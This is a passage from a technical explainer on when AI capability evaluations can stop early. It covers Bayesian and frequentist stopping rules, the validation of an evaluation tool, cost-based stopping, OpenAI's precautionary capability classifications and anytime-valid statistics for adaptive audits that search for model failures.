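Li and colleagues relax the rule slightly without losing the guarantee. They allow the value function to be updated during the evaluation, but correct each hand using a version learned only from earlier hands. In simulated Leduc games with a target of ±0.1 chips, the evaluation took a median of 3,078 hands with a value function fixed at the start, 2,280 with one learned from past hands, and 1,786 with one based on perfect knowledge of the opponent.

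## Does a Bayesian evaluator need to worry about when testing stopped?

The corrections described so far control how often a procedure errs over many uses. A Bayesian evaluator asks how probable each success rate is, given the results in hand. The evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the success rate before testing. Multiplying it by the likelihood, the probability of the observed results at each rate, gives the posterior, the updated distribution. Many Bayesians hold, correctly, that the reason for stopping does not affect this calculation, but this gives the evaluator less protection than their claim implies.

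### The stopping rule principle

Suppose a model passes 7 of 18 trials, and two evaluators want to know whether its success rate exceeds 20%. One planned to run 18 trials. The other planned to stop at the eleventh failure, which came on trial 18. A model with a 20% success rate would do at least this well 5.1% of the time under the first plan and 3.8% under the second. At the 5% significance level, only the second evaluator concludes that the rate exceeds 20%, even though both saw the same results.

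A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion either way. Any particular sequence of 7 passes and 11 failures has probability p<sup>7</sup>(1 − p)<sup>11</sup> under both plans. The plans differ only in how many such sequences are possible, 31,824 under the first and 19,448 under the second. These counts do not depend on p, so they cancel out of the posterior. If both evaluators considered every success rate equally probable beforehand, both find a 97.7% probability that the rate is above 20%.

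Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, state the stopping rule principle, which holds that the evidence a sequential experiment gives about an unknown quantity should not depend on the stopping rule. They derive it from the broader likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in an experiment lies in the likelihood. The statistician George Barnard had proposed the stopping rule principle in the late 1940s because he was reluctant to let an experimenter's intentions affect the conclusions.

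Their best-known argument concerns a scientist who brings a statistician 100 measurements with z = 2. The result is significant if the scientist always meant to stop at 100. But the scientist would have taken 100 more if the first batch had not been significant, so Pocock's limit of 2.18 applies and the result is not significant. The scientist takes the second batch and gets z = 2.1 overall, which is still too low, although it would have been significant if the scientist had taken all 200 without checking partway. If z had been 2.2, the statistician would have needed to know whether the scientist planned a third batch. If that plan depended on a grant, the statistician could not have judged significance until the grant was decided.

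This argument matters for AI evaluation because teams seldom record what they would have done next. Group-sequential methods solve this problem with a written plan, but an outsider who receives only the results cannot apply that solution.

The principle holds only if the decision to stop carries no information about the success rate beyond what is in the recorded data. Berger and Wolpert give the example of observations that arrive once a second if the true rate is 49% and once an hour if it is 51%. An analyst who has 60 observations and ignores how long they took discards the evidence that would show which rate is true. Agent evaluations can also break the condition if successful runs finish sooner, so the timing belongs in the data.

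The principle also applies only to analyzing the results. An evaluator still has to choose when to stop, and some stopping rules waste more trials than others. Berger and Wolpert quote the statistician Frank Anscombe's claim that "Sequential analysis is a hoax" and then add this qualification.

### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

In *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), a post on her blog, the philosopher Deborah Mayo defends the opposite view. She takes the significance level of a sequential test to be the probability of finding a nominally significant result at any point up to stopping. She argues that the evaluator needs this number before testing to control errors, and afterwards to judge how well the test has probed the claim, because a procedure that was nearly certain to find an effect even if none existed gives little reason to believe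 in one.

Her earlier post, *u phil blogging the likelihood principle new summary* (2012), describes a researcher who takes measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and stops after 169. Under the stopping rule principle, this result means the same as one from a researcher who planned 169 measurements. But according to the earlier table, a test repeated 169 times gives a false alarm more than 37% of the time.

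Berger and Wolpert concede that if the Bayesian's prior treats all values as equally plausible, the 95% interval after such a run always excludes zero, even when the true value is zero. They reply that this prior gives zero no special standing. A Bayesian who thinks there may be no effect should put some probability on exactly zero, which changes the conclusion considerably.

Suppose "no effect" starts at even odds, and any real effect is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to that of a single measurement. In Mayo's example, a result 1.96 standard errors from zero after 169 measurements then favours "no effect" by almost 2 to 1. After 10,000 measurements, even a result 3 standard errors from zero slightly favours "no effect", because an effect that small would be surprising if real effects tend to be as large as the prior assumes.

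These odds are a Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other, with each probability averaged over that hypothesis's prior. When the null hypothesis is a single exact value, the Bayes factor against it equals the sceptic's wealth in the betting game. If the null is true, the Bayes factor therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, whatever the prior on the alternative, so a researcher cannot guarantee reaching 20 by continuing to sample.

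The protection depends on how high the Bayes factor limit is. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) cites simulations by the psychologist John Kruschke in which a researcher tests a fair coin for up to 1,500 flips. When the researcher used a Bayes factor to decide when to stop, they wrongly rejected fairness in just over 20% of runs. By the same reasoning, a rate that high is possible only if the limit was below 5.

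### Priors that nobody would bet on

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians. He simulated thousands of experiments, half with no effect and half with an effect drawn from the prior, and stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended at any given odds, say 3.5 to 1, the two hypotheses were true in about that ratio, so the posterior odds were calibrated despite early stopping.

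De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated the simulation and agreed with it. They then made one change, computing the odds with a standard default prior, a Cauchy distribution, but generating the data from a fixed, realistic effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With a fixed sample size, the reported odds were slightly off. When they used the odds to decide when to stop, the reported odds were on average significantly higher than the true ones. They found the same with other effect sizes.

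The calibration holds on average if reality resembles draws from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald ask whether Bayesians believe their priors. Jeffreys' prior, a common default for a pass rate, makes a rate within one point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as a rate within one point of 50%. Anyone who believed this should accept a bet that wins 11 cents in the first case and loses a dollar in the second. De Heide and Grünwald offered this bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, and most declined. The form of Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule, so an evaluator who uses it cannot claim that the stopping rule is irrelevant.

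They conclude that only someone whose prior expresses real beliefs can ignore the stopping rule, and that even then, stopping early makes the conclusions more sensitive to the prior. Automated evaluation tools nearly always use default priors, so this criticism applies to them.

### Two guarantees for one verdict

An evaluator might start with every success rate equally probable, test in batches of five up to 30 trials, and declare a model "above 20%" as soon as the posterior probability of that claim reaches 95%. The thresholds are then 3 passes in 5 trials, 5 in 10, 6 in 15, 7 in 20, 9 in 25 and 10 in 30. With these thresholds, the evaluator declares a model with a true rate of exactly 20% to be above 20% in 15.4% of evaluations, and without a cap on trials this would approach 100%. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the figure with the cap is 98.7%.

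The evaluator's 95% is accurate because it refers to the share of correct verdicts among models whose rates follow the prior. The table gives the share of wrong verdicts for three groups of models.

| Models tested | Share of "above 20%" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| Rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, as the prior assumes | At most 5% |
| Half at 20%, half at 50% | 14% |
| Nine in ten at 20%, one in ten at 50% | 58% |

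Berger and Wolpert object that a frequentist test's false-alarm rate, which is calculated at a fixed truth, does not show how often a positive verdict is wrong. That also depends on how common the capability is, which is the kind of information a prior supplies. The 30-trial test discussed earlier has a false-alarm rate of 2.6% and misses the capability 4.9% of the time. If only one model in a hundred has the capability, nearly three-quarters of the test's "reached" verdicts are false.

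For a decision about safeguards, a limit on the error rate at each fixed success rate seems the better main guarantee, because nobody knows the distribution of dangerous capabilities among future models and a developer can choose which models to submit. The evaluator can have this guarantee and still use the prior to interpret the result. A Bayes factor that compares rates above 20% with exactly 20%, the hardest case for the null hypothesis, keeps false alarms within 5% if the alarm threshold is 20. De Heide and Grünwald caution that most null hypotheses covering many values do not allow this guarantee.

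*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) reports simulations in which stopping on a Bayes factor kept false positives at or below 5%, even when the prior was wrong. O'Brien-Fleming limits and confidence sequences also stayed within 5%. The Bayesian estimates were more accurate than the usual ones when the prior was good, but not when it was bad, and in one case they were worse.

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance makes a similar compromise. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), it emphasises simulating a Bayesian design to see how often it errs and, where appropriate, adjusting the design to meet a conventional false-alarm rate. In specific cases, a company may justify a design by Bayesian measures alone if the agency agrees.

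### How optstop decides

The rules above stop testing when the evidence favours a verdict. Precision-based stopping ends it when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough, wherever the estimate lies. This gives the evaluator less opportunity to stop on a lucky streak, because it treats high and low scores of equal uncertainty alike. In Kruschke's coin simulations, a precision rule never led to a fair coin being judged unfair. Luck still matters somewhat, because intervals for pass/fail scores are narrowest near 0% and 100%, so a run of early failures makes an estimate look more certain than it is.

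By default, AISI's tool optstop stops testing when the 97% credible interval, which holds 97% of the posterior probability, is less than 5 points wide. Pilditch cites the stopping rule principle as a key reason for the Bayesian approach.

The tool estimates a separate success rate for every item and assumes that these rates come from a common distribution. For pass/fail scores, the steps are:

1. The typical item's rate gets a prior centred on 50%, with about 95% of its weight between 5% and 95%.
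2. A second parameter measures how much items differ, and the model learns it from the data.
3. Each item's estimate combines its own results with those of the others, so an item with two trials leans heavily on the rest and an item with ten leans less.
4. The tool averages the item rates and checks the width of the interval around that average at regular points during the run.

This is a hierarchical model. Its advantage for early stopping is that items can have unequal numbers of trials without distorting the overall estimate.

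Graded scores need a different method. For marks on a scale such as 0 to 10, optstop tracks the most common mark and stops when either that mark or the spread of marks is well determined. For continuous scores, it uses each item's average.

A fallback rule ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The tool fits a line to the last 15 interval widths and stops if the line is nearly flat and not getting steeper. This prevents a run that might otherwise take thousands of trials, but it leaves the evaluator with a wider interval than promised.

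The last part is a safeguard for weak models, since a few successes in hundreds of attempts can matter for safety. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by 5 before comparing it with the target, so the interval must be less than 1 percentage point wide instead of 5. It also makes the fallback rule five times as strict.

### Nine settings of about 2,000 trials

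Pilditch tested the tool on 200 items with ten repeats each. Every planned trial ran, and the software recorded where it would have stopped, so the full and shortened results came from the same answers. The nine settings covered three kinds of score at three levels of performance. The three pass/fail settings were GPT-3.5 Turbo on hard competition mathematics (about 5% correct), GPT-4o on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (about 50%) and GPT-4o on MMLU (about 83%). The other six used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on WritingBench, with answers capped at 50, 500 or 5,000 tokens to vary the quality.

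| Type of score | Average share of trials saved |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 73% |
| Marks from 0 to 10 | 75% |
| Continuous | 95% |

The savings in individual settings ranged from 57% to 97%. Scores from the shortened versions differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pilditch compared each item's average in the two versions and pooled the nine settings. The pooled difference was +0.0003, with a 97% interval from −0.002 to +0.003, well inside the ±0.02 range he had chosen as negligible.

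The results support the claim that most of these trials were unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence for the stopping rule itself. Pilditch also drew fixed samples of the same sizes in 100 random orders, and their averages were within 0.017 of the full score for pass/fail items and 0.003 for continuous ones. As in the test on 206 vision-language models, the rule mainly helped by finding the right sample size without a guess. Ten repeats of every item is also a generous baseline, since a single pass over 200 items already cuts 90% of the trials. Pilditch notes that leaner designs leave less to cut. With 100 items and five repeats, the tool saved about 60%.

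The tests also used public question-and-answer and writing benchmarks, two old models, and no agent tasks, where trials cost most.

### The items that the test never reached

In the continuous settings, optstop stopped after 54, 100 and 142 trials. It gave one trial to each item before repeating any, so it left between 58 and 146 of the 200 items untried. It also stopped early, after 152 items, in one of the settings with marks from 0 to 10. The conference abstract of Pilditch's paper claims the method "preserves full benchmark coverage". The August 2026 version says, more accurately, that every item stays eligible for sampling.

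The pooled figure of +0.0003 comes from comparing only items that appear in both versions, so it cannot detect an error caused by skipping items. The largest gap in the study was for continuous scores with the longest answers, where the overall score moved by 0.022 but the matched items moved by only 0.003. Most of that gap therefore came from which items the shortened run had reached. An error of 0.022 is small, but the error could be larger on a benchmark with a few hard, important items. Optstop relies on a random order of items, and Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, does not shuffle them by default.

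Pooling also makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. When analyzed separately, three of the nine settings were undecided at the chosen margin, including two of the three pass/fail ones. The pooled model settled them by assuming they resembled the other six. With a margin of ±0.05, which matches the tool's target, the two undecided pass/fail settings count as equivalent even without pooling.

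For marks from 0 to 10, the tool estimated the most common mark, which can differ from the average. When Pilditch replayed each of the three settings in 15 random orders, the tool's interval contained the full run's average in 0, 12 and 1 of them, respectively. An evaluator who plans to report an average should calculate a new interval for it.

### Why a 94% interval held 80% of the time

Pilditch also simulated pass/fail evaluations with known true success rates, using 20, 50 or 100 items with ten repeats each. The 94% interval contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and an alternative model did no better. He attributes the shortfall to finite samples and to the way the model estimates a population average. He also distinguishes guaranteeing a narrow interval, as the tool does, from guaranteeing how often the interval contains the true rate.

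The figures fit a simpler explanation, that the interval describes only the average over the items tested and leaves out the chance that another draw of items would have been easier or harder. In the simulation, differences between items and luck within items contributed equally to the error, so the true error was about 1.4 times as large as the interval allowed for. A nominal 94% interval should then contain the true value about 82% of the time. If this is right, testing more items would not close the gap between 94% and 82%, and repeating each item more times would widen it.

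In GPT-4o's run on GPQA Diamond, Optstop stopped after 815 trials with an interval of about ±2.5 points. An interval that narrow would have taken almost 1,900 independent trials at a 50% success rate. Optstop could stop sooner because it treated the 198 questions as fixed, and GPT-4o evidently got many of them consistently right or consistently wrong. The score predicts how the model would do on new questions of the same kind only to within roughly ±6 points. The narrow interval is enough for comparing two models on these exact questions, but a decision about safeguards needs the wider one because it usually concerns the ability that the questions represent.

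The simulation used fixed sample sizes, so it does not show how the stopping rule affects coverage. Optstop's item-level prior raises a related doubt because it depends on the data. It adds imaginary passes and failures, a little over two at most, in proportion to the pass rate seen so far. Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle does not strictly cover such a prior, but argues that the prior's influence has faded by the time an item can stop. That seems right for pass/fail items. Ten straight passes leave an item's interval about 24 points wide, and getting it below the 5-point target takes nearly 60 identical results in a row. No pass/fail item in the validation could have met that target within its ten repeats.

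The priors for whole tasks are fixed, so the principle covers them, but they are defaults of the kind de Heide and Grünwald criticise. A prior centred on 50% suits a typical benchmark better than a test for a dangerous capability, where most models may have success rates close to zero.

### A safeguard that never switched on

The lowest setting in the validation was about 5% correct, well above the 1% that triggers the safeguard. Pilditch tested the safeguard separately on artificial data from a model with a nominal success rate of 1%, though the rate in the simulated results was 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%, about four times too high. With the width multiplied by 5, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. Multiplying by 10 or 50 used most of the 2,000 trials and improved the estimate little further.

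However, the safeguard in these runs was set to trigger at 10% rather than the default 1%. In the unprotected run, the estimate was 2.7% when testing stopped, probably because the prior was still pulling it up towards 50%. If the default trigger relies on that estimate, the safeguard would not have triggered, and the run would have ended after the same 120 trials. An evaluator who expects very low success rates should therefore raise the trigger or move the prior, both of which the tool allows, and try the settings on artificial data first.

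The fallback rule has a similar gap. At its default settings, it did not trigger in any of the nine validation runs. Pilditch tested it with a slope tolerance 100 times higher, and all nine artificial runs then stopped with 75% to 81% of their trials unused, regardless of the precision the evaluator had requested.

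## How should the cost of a wrong verdict set the stopping point?

An evaluator who sets both error rates at 5% has decided how often to accept each mistake, usually without saying what either would cost. The evaluator could instead start from those costs and work out when another trial is no longer worth running. This is an optimal stopping problem. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* gives other examples, such as deciding when to replace a machine or hire a secretary.

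*Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick, 1949) describes a general problem in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses whether to stop and act or make another observation. Each observation has a cost, and a wrong action causes a loss. Applying this to a capability test requires four inputs: a prior probability that the model has the capability, the loss from a false alarm, the loss from a missed capability, and the cost per trial.

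The example is again the test of a 20% success rate against 40%. The loss, measured in trials, is 1 for each trial run, 50 for a false alarm and 500 for a missed capability.

### Stopping now or paying for another trial

Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the model's success rate is 40% and a 90% chance that it is 20%. "Reached" then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 50, or 45, and "not reached" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 500, or 50. If testing stopped here, "reached" would be the better verdict, even though the evaluator thinks it is probably wrong. It is the better verdict whenever the chance that the success rate is 40% is above one in eleven.

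The model has a 22% chance of passing one more trial. A pass would raise the probability that it has the capability to 18%, and a failure would lower it to 7.7%, making "not reached" the better verdict. Averaged over the two outcomes, the expected loss would be 39. Adding the cost of the trial gives 40, which is less than the expected loss of 45 from stopping now, so the trial is worth running.

If the evaluator starts at 50% instead, a single trial has no value, because even after a failure the chance that the model has the capability would be 43% and the verdict would still be "reached".

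A trial that cannot change the verdict by itself may still be worth running as the start of a longer test. At 30%, it takes six straight failures to switch the verdict to "not reached", so an evaluator who looks only one trial ahead would stop and accept an expected loss of 35. The best longer plan has an expected loss of about 32, including its trials. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, notes that investigators often look only one step ahead and that the results often seem satisfactory, though hardly anyone compares them with the best possible rule.

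Backward induction finds that rule by starting at the end. The evaluator supposes only one trial is left and calculates, for each probability that the model has the capability, whether to run it. With two trials left, the cost after each outcome of the next trial is already known, so the evaluator can make the same comparison. Repeating this for more and more trials eventually produces a table that no longer changes. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* credits the 1949 paper with using this method before Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, the general theory of such calculations, in the 1950s.

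### Two limits, set by the costs

For two simple hypotheses, the table always has a middle range of probabilities where testing is worthwhile, and the evaluator should stop outside it. Each trial moves the log-odds by the fixed amounts in Wald's test, so the edges of the range are limits on the log-likelihood ratio and the best rule is an SPRT. Blackwell and colleagues gave explicit solutions for two actions when every trial costs the same.

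Suppose the loss is 50 for wrongly declaring "reached" and 500 for wrongly declaring "not reached". The evaluator should then keep testing while the probability that the model has the capability is between about 2.5% and about 42%, declaring "not reached" if it falls to the lower limit and "reached" if it rises to the upper one. At the upper limit, the model is still slightly more likely to lack the capability than to have it.

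The limits are harder to calculate when a model could have any success rate, and Chernoff writes that backward induction has been effective on very few, rather simple problems. His alternative, which dates to 1959, needs no table. The evaluator stops when the expected loss of the best verdict falls to about the cost of a trial.

Taking "about" literally, the evaluator would declare "reached" once the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 50, and "not reached" once the chance of a missed capability is at most 1 in 500. At even prior odds, this puts the limits at ln 49, or +3.9, and −ln 499, or −6.2. Declaring "reached" then takes six straight passes, and declaring "not reached" takes 22 straight failures.

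Such a test never stops too early, because no trial can reduce the loss by more than the whole amount remaining. In this example, though, it stops far too late. It takes about 68 trials on average for a model at 20% and about 40 for a model at 40%, so its expected loss is about 54 trials. At even odds, declaring "reached" without running any trials has an expected loss of 25, which no test can beat. A false alarm counts as a loss of only 50 trials, fewer than the test uses on average to show that a harmless model is harmless.

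The rule runs too many trials because it weighs one trial against the whole remaining expected loss from a wrong verdict, and one trial removes only a small part of that loss. The average trial moves the log-odds by about 0.1, which cuts the expected loss by roughly a tenth. Near the limits, another trial is therefore worth running only while the expected loss is greater than the equivalent of about 13 or 14 trials. Limits of +3.9 and −6.2 are close to the best if a false alarm is as bad as running about 700 extra trials and a missed capability is as bad as running about 6,500.

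| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed capability | Chance of the capability before testing | Straight passes for "reached" | Straight failures for "not reached" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 50% | 0 (no testing) | – |
| 50 | 500 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| 700 | 6,500 | 50% | 6 | 22 |

Chernoff claims only that the loss at stopping should be of the same order of magnitude as the cost of a trial. He proved the rule optimal only in the limit as that cost becomes very small compared with the losses, and he calls the approach "very coarse" for moderate sample sizes. A factor of 13 makes no difference in that limit, but it determines whether to test at all in the first row of the table.

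*How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* (Heesen, 2013) solves a simpler case exactly, with similar results. Two hypotheses begin at even odds, either mistake brings the same loss, and observations are equally reliable under both hypotheses. If a mistake is at most 13 times as bad as making one observation, the best plan is to make at most one observation. If it is 100 times as bad, it is never best to keep observing until one hypothesis leads by more than four observations, however unreliable each observation is. Heesen concludes that only the most important questions deserve extensive investigation.

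Decisions about safeguards usually belong in that class. Agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost a little under two dollars each. If a false alarm cost only as much as 50 trials, it would cost less than $100, implausibly little for a decision that delays or restricts a release. Much higher stakes do not require much longer tests. Multiplying both losses by ten moves each limit out by ln 10, or 2.3, which adds about 25 trials on average for a model at 20% and about 22 for a model at 40%.

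### Precautionary classifications at OpenAI

Several of OpenAI's decisions reflect this asymmetry. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, calls for stronger safeguards at two levels, High and Critical. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in cybersecurity.

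In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On September 1 it named Astra its first model at that level.

In all three cases OpenAI acted on a verdict of "reached" before the evidence for it was strong. The best rule does the same when missing a capability is far worse than raising a false alarm. "Cannot rule out" corresponds to a test that has not crossed its lower limit. In the example, that result is enough for an alarm if the probability that "reached" is correct is above 42%, or above 1 in 11 (about 9%) if no further testing is possible.

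But OpenAI's announcements gave no probability, losses or evidence threshold, so an outsider cannot tell how much reassuring evidence would have led to the opposite verdict. "Cannot rule out" is also true of almost any model after a short enough test. To use the phrase as a stopping rule, a developer would have to state how much testing would rule the capability out.

The Astra case also differs from the textbook problem in a way that probably favours OpenAI, which added safeguards while it went on evaluating. The formal rule allows only continuing to test or giving a final verdict. Interim safeguards reduce the harm a capable model can do before the verdict, but they make each further day of testing more burdensome. If they impose little burden and are easy to reverse, they are often better than either a hasty verdict or a long test without protection.

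### When some trials cost more than others

So far every trial has cost the same. When costs differ, Chernoff suggests comparing the information each kind of trial gives per unit of cost. The best kind of trial can depend on the likely verdict, since one kind may be good at confirming a capability and another at ruling it out.

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that act as judges. An evaluator has one yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed solution to a maths problem is correct, and can put it to any of several models, one query at a time. Each model has a price, an average response time and two accuracies, one for when the correct answer is yes and one for when it is no. The evaluator stops querying when the chance of a wrong answer falls below a set level.

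The exact best policy may need every available model, but the paper proves that a policy using only two is nearly optimal when the permitted error is very low. These are the model that most cheaply confirms a yes and the model that most cheaply confirms a no. The evaluator queries whichever one matches the answer that currently looks more likely. In one constructed example, where each model is five times as informative on its own side, relying on a single model costs three times as much as using both.

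The paper also compares sequential querying with a plan that fixes the number of queries in advance. If each answer is only slightly informative, the fixed plan needs four times as many queries in the limit as the permitted error goes to zero. The difference is smaller at ordinary error rates. By the formulas used earlier for Wald's test, the fixed plan needs about twice as many queries when both error rates are 5%, and 2.8 times as many when both are 0.1%.

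Li, Liang and colleagues simulated their policy with the measured accuracies, prices and response times of 18 models on 1,084 university-level maths solutions. When response time had a linear cost, the two-specialist policy came within a few percent of the best benchmark at strict confidence levels. The gap was largest at loose confidence levels, where Chernoff's approach is also weak.

The simulation drew every answer independently, so it cannot test the paper's most doubtful assumption, that a model's second answer to a question is independent evidence. A model that misjudges a proof once will often misjudge it again for the same reason, so repeated queries would make the evaluator far more confident than the evidence justifies. The paper also uses the same error limit for both verdicts, but an evaluator deciding on safeguards would want a stricter limit on wrong "not reached" verdicts.

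### A cost-benefit rule for finding errors

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses costs differently, to decide how many of a neural network's predictions people should check. Checking an image costs c, and finding an error is worth v. The evaluator starts with the images the network is least sure about, so errors become rarer over time. Checking another image is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error is above c/v. If a check costs $1 and an error is worth $20, testing should stop when the chance of finding one falls below 5%.

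AdaStop estimates that chance from the last 20 images. On one set of 10,000 images, it stopped after checking 23.5% of them and had found 79% of the errors. The value of the errors found minus the cost of checking was 16,552, compared with 13,920 for checking every image. Across three image datasets and four network designs, it found 65% to 84% of the errors.

Other rules did better than AdaStop on the paper's own measure. Stopping after 50 images in a row without an error gave a net value of 18,272, and AdaStop reached only 90% of the net value of checking the half of the images that looked most suspicious. This is probably because AdaStop's window is only 20 images. If 5% of the images still contain errors, 20 in a row will be clean 36% of the time, and AdaStop checks for this after every image. When the images came in random order, it stopped after about 1% of them.

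The window also prevents the stopping point from reflecting the cost of an error. All thresholds from 1% to 5% led to the same stopping point, which Shen and colleagues attribute to sharp drops in the error rate. But the share of errors among 20 images can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, so every threshold in that range means "no errors in the last 20". An evaluator who considers an error as bad as 100 checks therefore stops at the same point as one who considers it as bad as 20. A cost-based rule needs an estimate precise enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 5% one.

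### Putting a number on severe harm

The main objection to this approach is that nobody knows how much harm a missed capability would cause. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that even the value of finding an error in an image classifier may be uncertain. The harm from a model that helps someone carry out a cyberattack is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who uses the model, what defences exist and what similar models already offer. Putting a precise figure on that harm could also make a guess look more reliable than it is.

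The usual reply is that evaluators cannot avoid putting a cost on wrong verdicts, because any choice of error rates implies one. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), a set of lecture notes, points out that the optimality theorem for Wald's test mentions no losses, prior or cost per trial, but its proof uses all three. The same argument can be used to work out the costs that a test's limits imply. At even prior odds, the limits of ±2.944 from the earlier test with 5% error rates are best if either mistake costs as much as roughly 300 trials. An evaluator who allows 10% false alarms and 1% missed capabilities is acting as if a false alarm costs about 200 trials and a missed capability about 1,300.

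The implied numbers also depend on the prior. An evaluator who thinks only one model in ten has the capability, and still uses limits of ±2.944, will declare "reached" when the probability that the model has it rises to 68%, but "not reached" only when that probability falls to 0.6%. With this prior, equal error rates therefore don't treat the two mistakes as equally bad.

This reply shows that evaluators can't avoid the numbers, but not that they can estimate them well. The method is still usable because rough estimates do little damage if they overstate the loss from missing a capability. Suppose the true losses are 700 and 6,500 trials, for which the best test has an expected total loss of about 65. Setting the loss for missed capabilities ten times too high raises this to about 72, because the test runs longer on harmless models. Setting it ten times too low raises the total to about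 108, because the test misses more capable models. When the loss is uncertain by an order of magnitude, the evaluator should therefore choose a figure near the top of the range.

If the possible harm has no upper bound, the method gives no useful limit, because no run of failures is long enough to be reassuring. The evaluator then has to directly set a tolerable probability of missing the capability.

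Estimates of the losses also depend on who makes them. A developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, through delay and lost sales, while other people bear much of the harm from a missed capability. A developer that counted only its own losses could therefore stop testing too early and return a verdict of "not reached", even if its calculations were correct.

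## Can testing stop early when the evaluator is searching for failures?

Testing can stop early during a search for failures without losing its error guarantee, but the result measures something different from a benchmark score. Under the stopping rules described so far, the evaluator uses results only to decide when to stop. An evaluator searching for failures also uses them to choose what to test next. Red teams, which try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, work this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary developers often do too, with only 10 to 50 test cases and no fixed plan for choosing them or stopping.

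### Why a search gives the wrong average

Suppose 80% of a benchmark's items are routine, and the model passes 95% of them. It passes 30% of the other 20%, which are hard, so its overall pass rate is 82%. An auditor who expects failures on the hard items and spends 90 of 100 trials on them will see a pass rate of about 37%. More trials in the same proportions would make that figure more precise but bring it no closer to 82%.

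If every item had a known chance of selection, the auditor can recover the average by giving less weight to results from items that were more likely to be selected. In this example, ten trials on routine items then have to represent 80% of the benchmark. Aiming at the weak points therefore makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of about 5.6 points for the corrected average, compared with 3.8 for 100 trials on items drawn at random.

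Human testers who follow hunches have no selection probabilities with which to correct for their choices. Zhou and colleagues therefore test whether the model has any weak spot instead of estimating the average.

### Two hypotheses about one audit

They define a failure mode as a subgroup of questions that makes up at least a set share of the total, 5% in their experiments, and on which the model's average score is below a target, such as 85%. An audit then involves two null hypotheses:

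- The model's null is that no failure mode exists, so every subgroup of at least that size scores 85% or more.
- The auditor's null is that this particular search will succeed. Within a budget of m trials, it will settle on subgroups that score below 85% and stay there.

Rejecting the model's null means the model fails the audit, and rejecting the auditor's null means it passes. The two nulls cannot both be true, because a search cannot settle on a failure mode that does not exist. The auditor can therefore test each at the 5% level without correcting for running two tests.

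Both hypotheses can be false, however, if the model has a weak spot that this search would never find. In that case, "failed" and "passed" are both correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues prove that the hypotheses become exact opposites only in the limit as the budget grows, and only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists. Drawing questions at random and training a predictor of the model's score on them can meet this condition, as can some algorithms that balance exploring new areas against returning to weak ones. The theorem does not show how close a search comes to that limit after 40 or 250 trials.

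### Betting on where the model will fail

Each hypothesis has its own e-process. Before each trial, the auditor chooses a subgroup, draws a question from it at random, and bets that the model will score below 85%. If the auditor suspects a score of 50%, a failure multiplies the wealth by 3.33 and a pass multiplies it by 0.59. If the model's null is true, the bet does not increase the wealth on average in any subgroup, so the auditor can switch between subgroups freely. Three straight failures raise the wealth to 37, past the limit of 20.

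Zhou and colleagues add two refinements. The auditor can learn the suspected score from earlier results instead of fixing it in advance, and can split the initial money among bets that start at many different trials. Splitting the money helps because searches seldom find a weak spot immediately, and money reserved for a bet starting at trial 30 is not lost on the first 29 trials.

To show that the model has passed, the auditor bets the other way, starting at trial m. A search that has found nothing in 30 trials might still find a weakness on the 31st and keep using it, and the first 30 results can't rule that out. Zhou and colleagues prove that before trial m, no anytime-valid test at the 5% level can have more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a model.

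The second bet also grows slowly. If the auditor suspects a score of 95%, each pass multiplies the wealth by only 1.12, and each failure undoes about ten passes. The wealth takes at least 27 straight passes to reach 20. With m set at 40, the model therefore cannot pass the evaluation before about the 66th trial, although it could fail after three trials.

The verdicts differ in how long they take, and even more in what they prove. If the evidence crosses the limit for a failure mode, the audit establishes the weakness at the 5% error rate, however haphazard the search was. A passed audit shows only that at least one of the subgroups chosen from trial m onwards reached the target, so this search did not settle on a failure mode.

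### Searches on science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first simulated four versions of a model on the 448 questions of GPQA. All four scored at least 85% in biology and physics, but their chemistry scores were 25–40%, 50–75%, 60–77% and 92–96%, depending on the level of the question, so the last version had no failure mode. They ran 100 simulated audits per setting, each with up to 250 trials and m set at 40.

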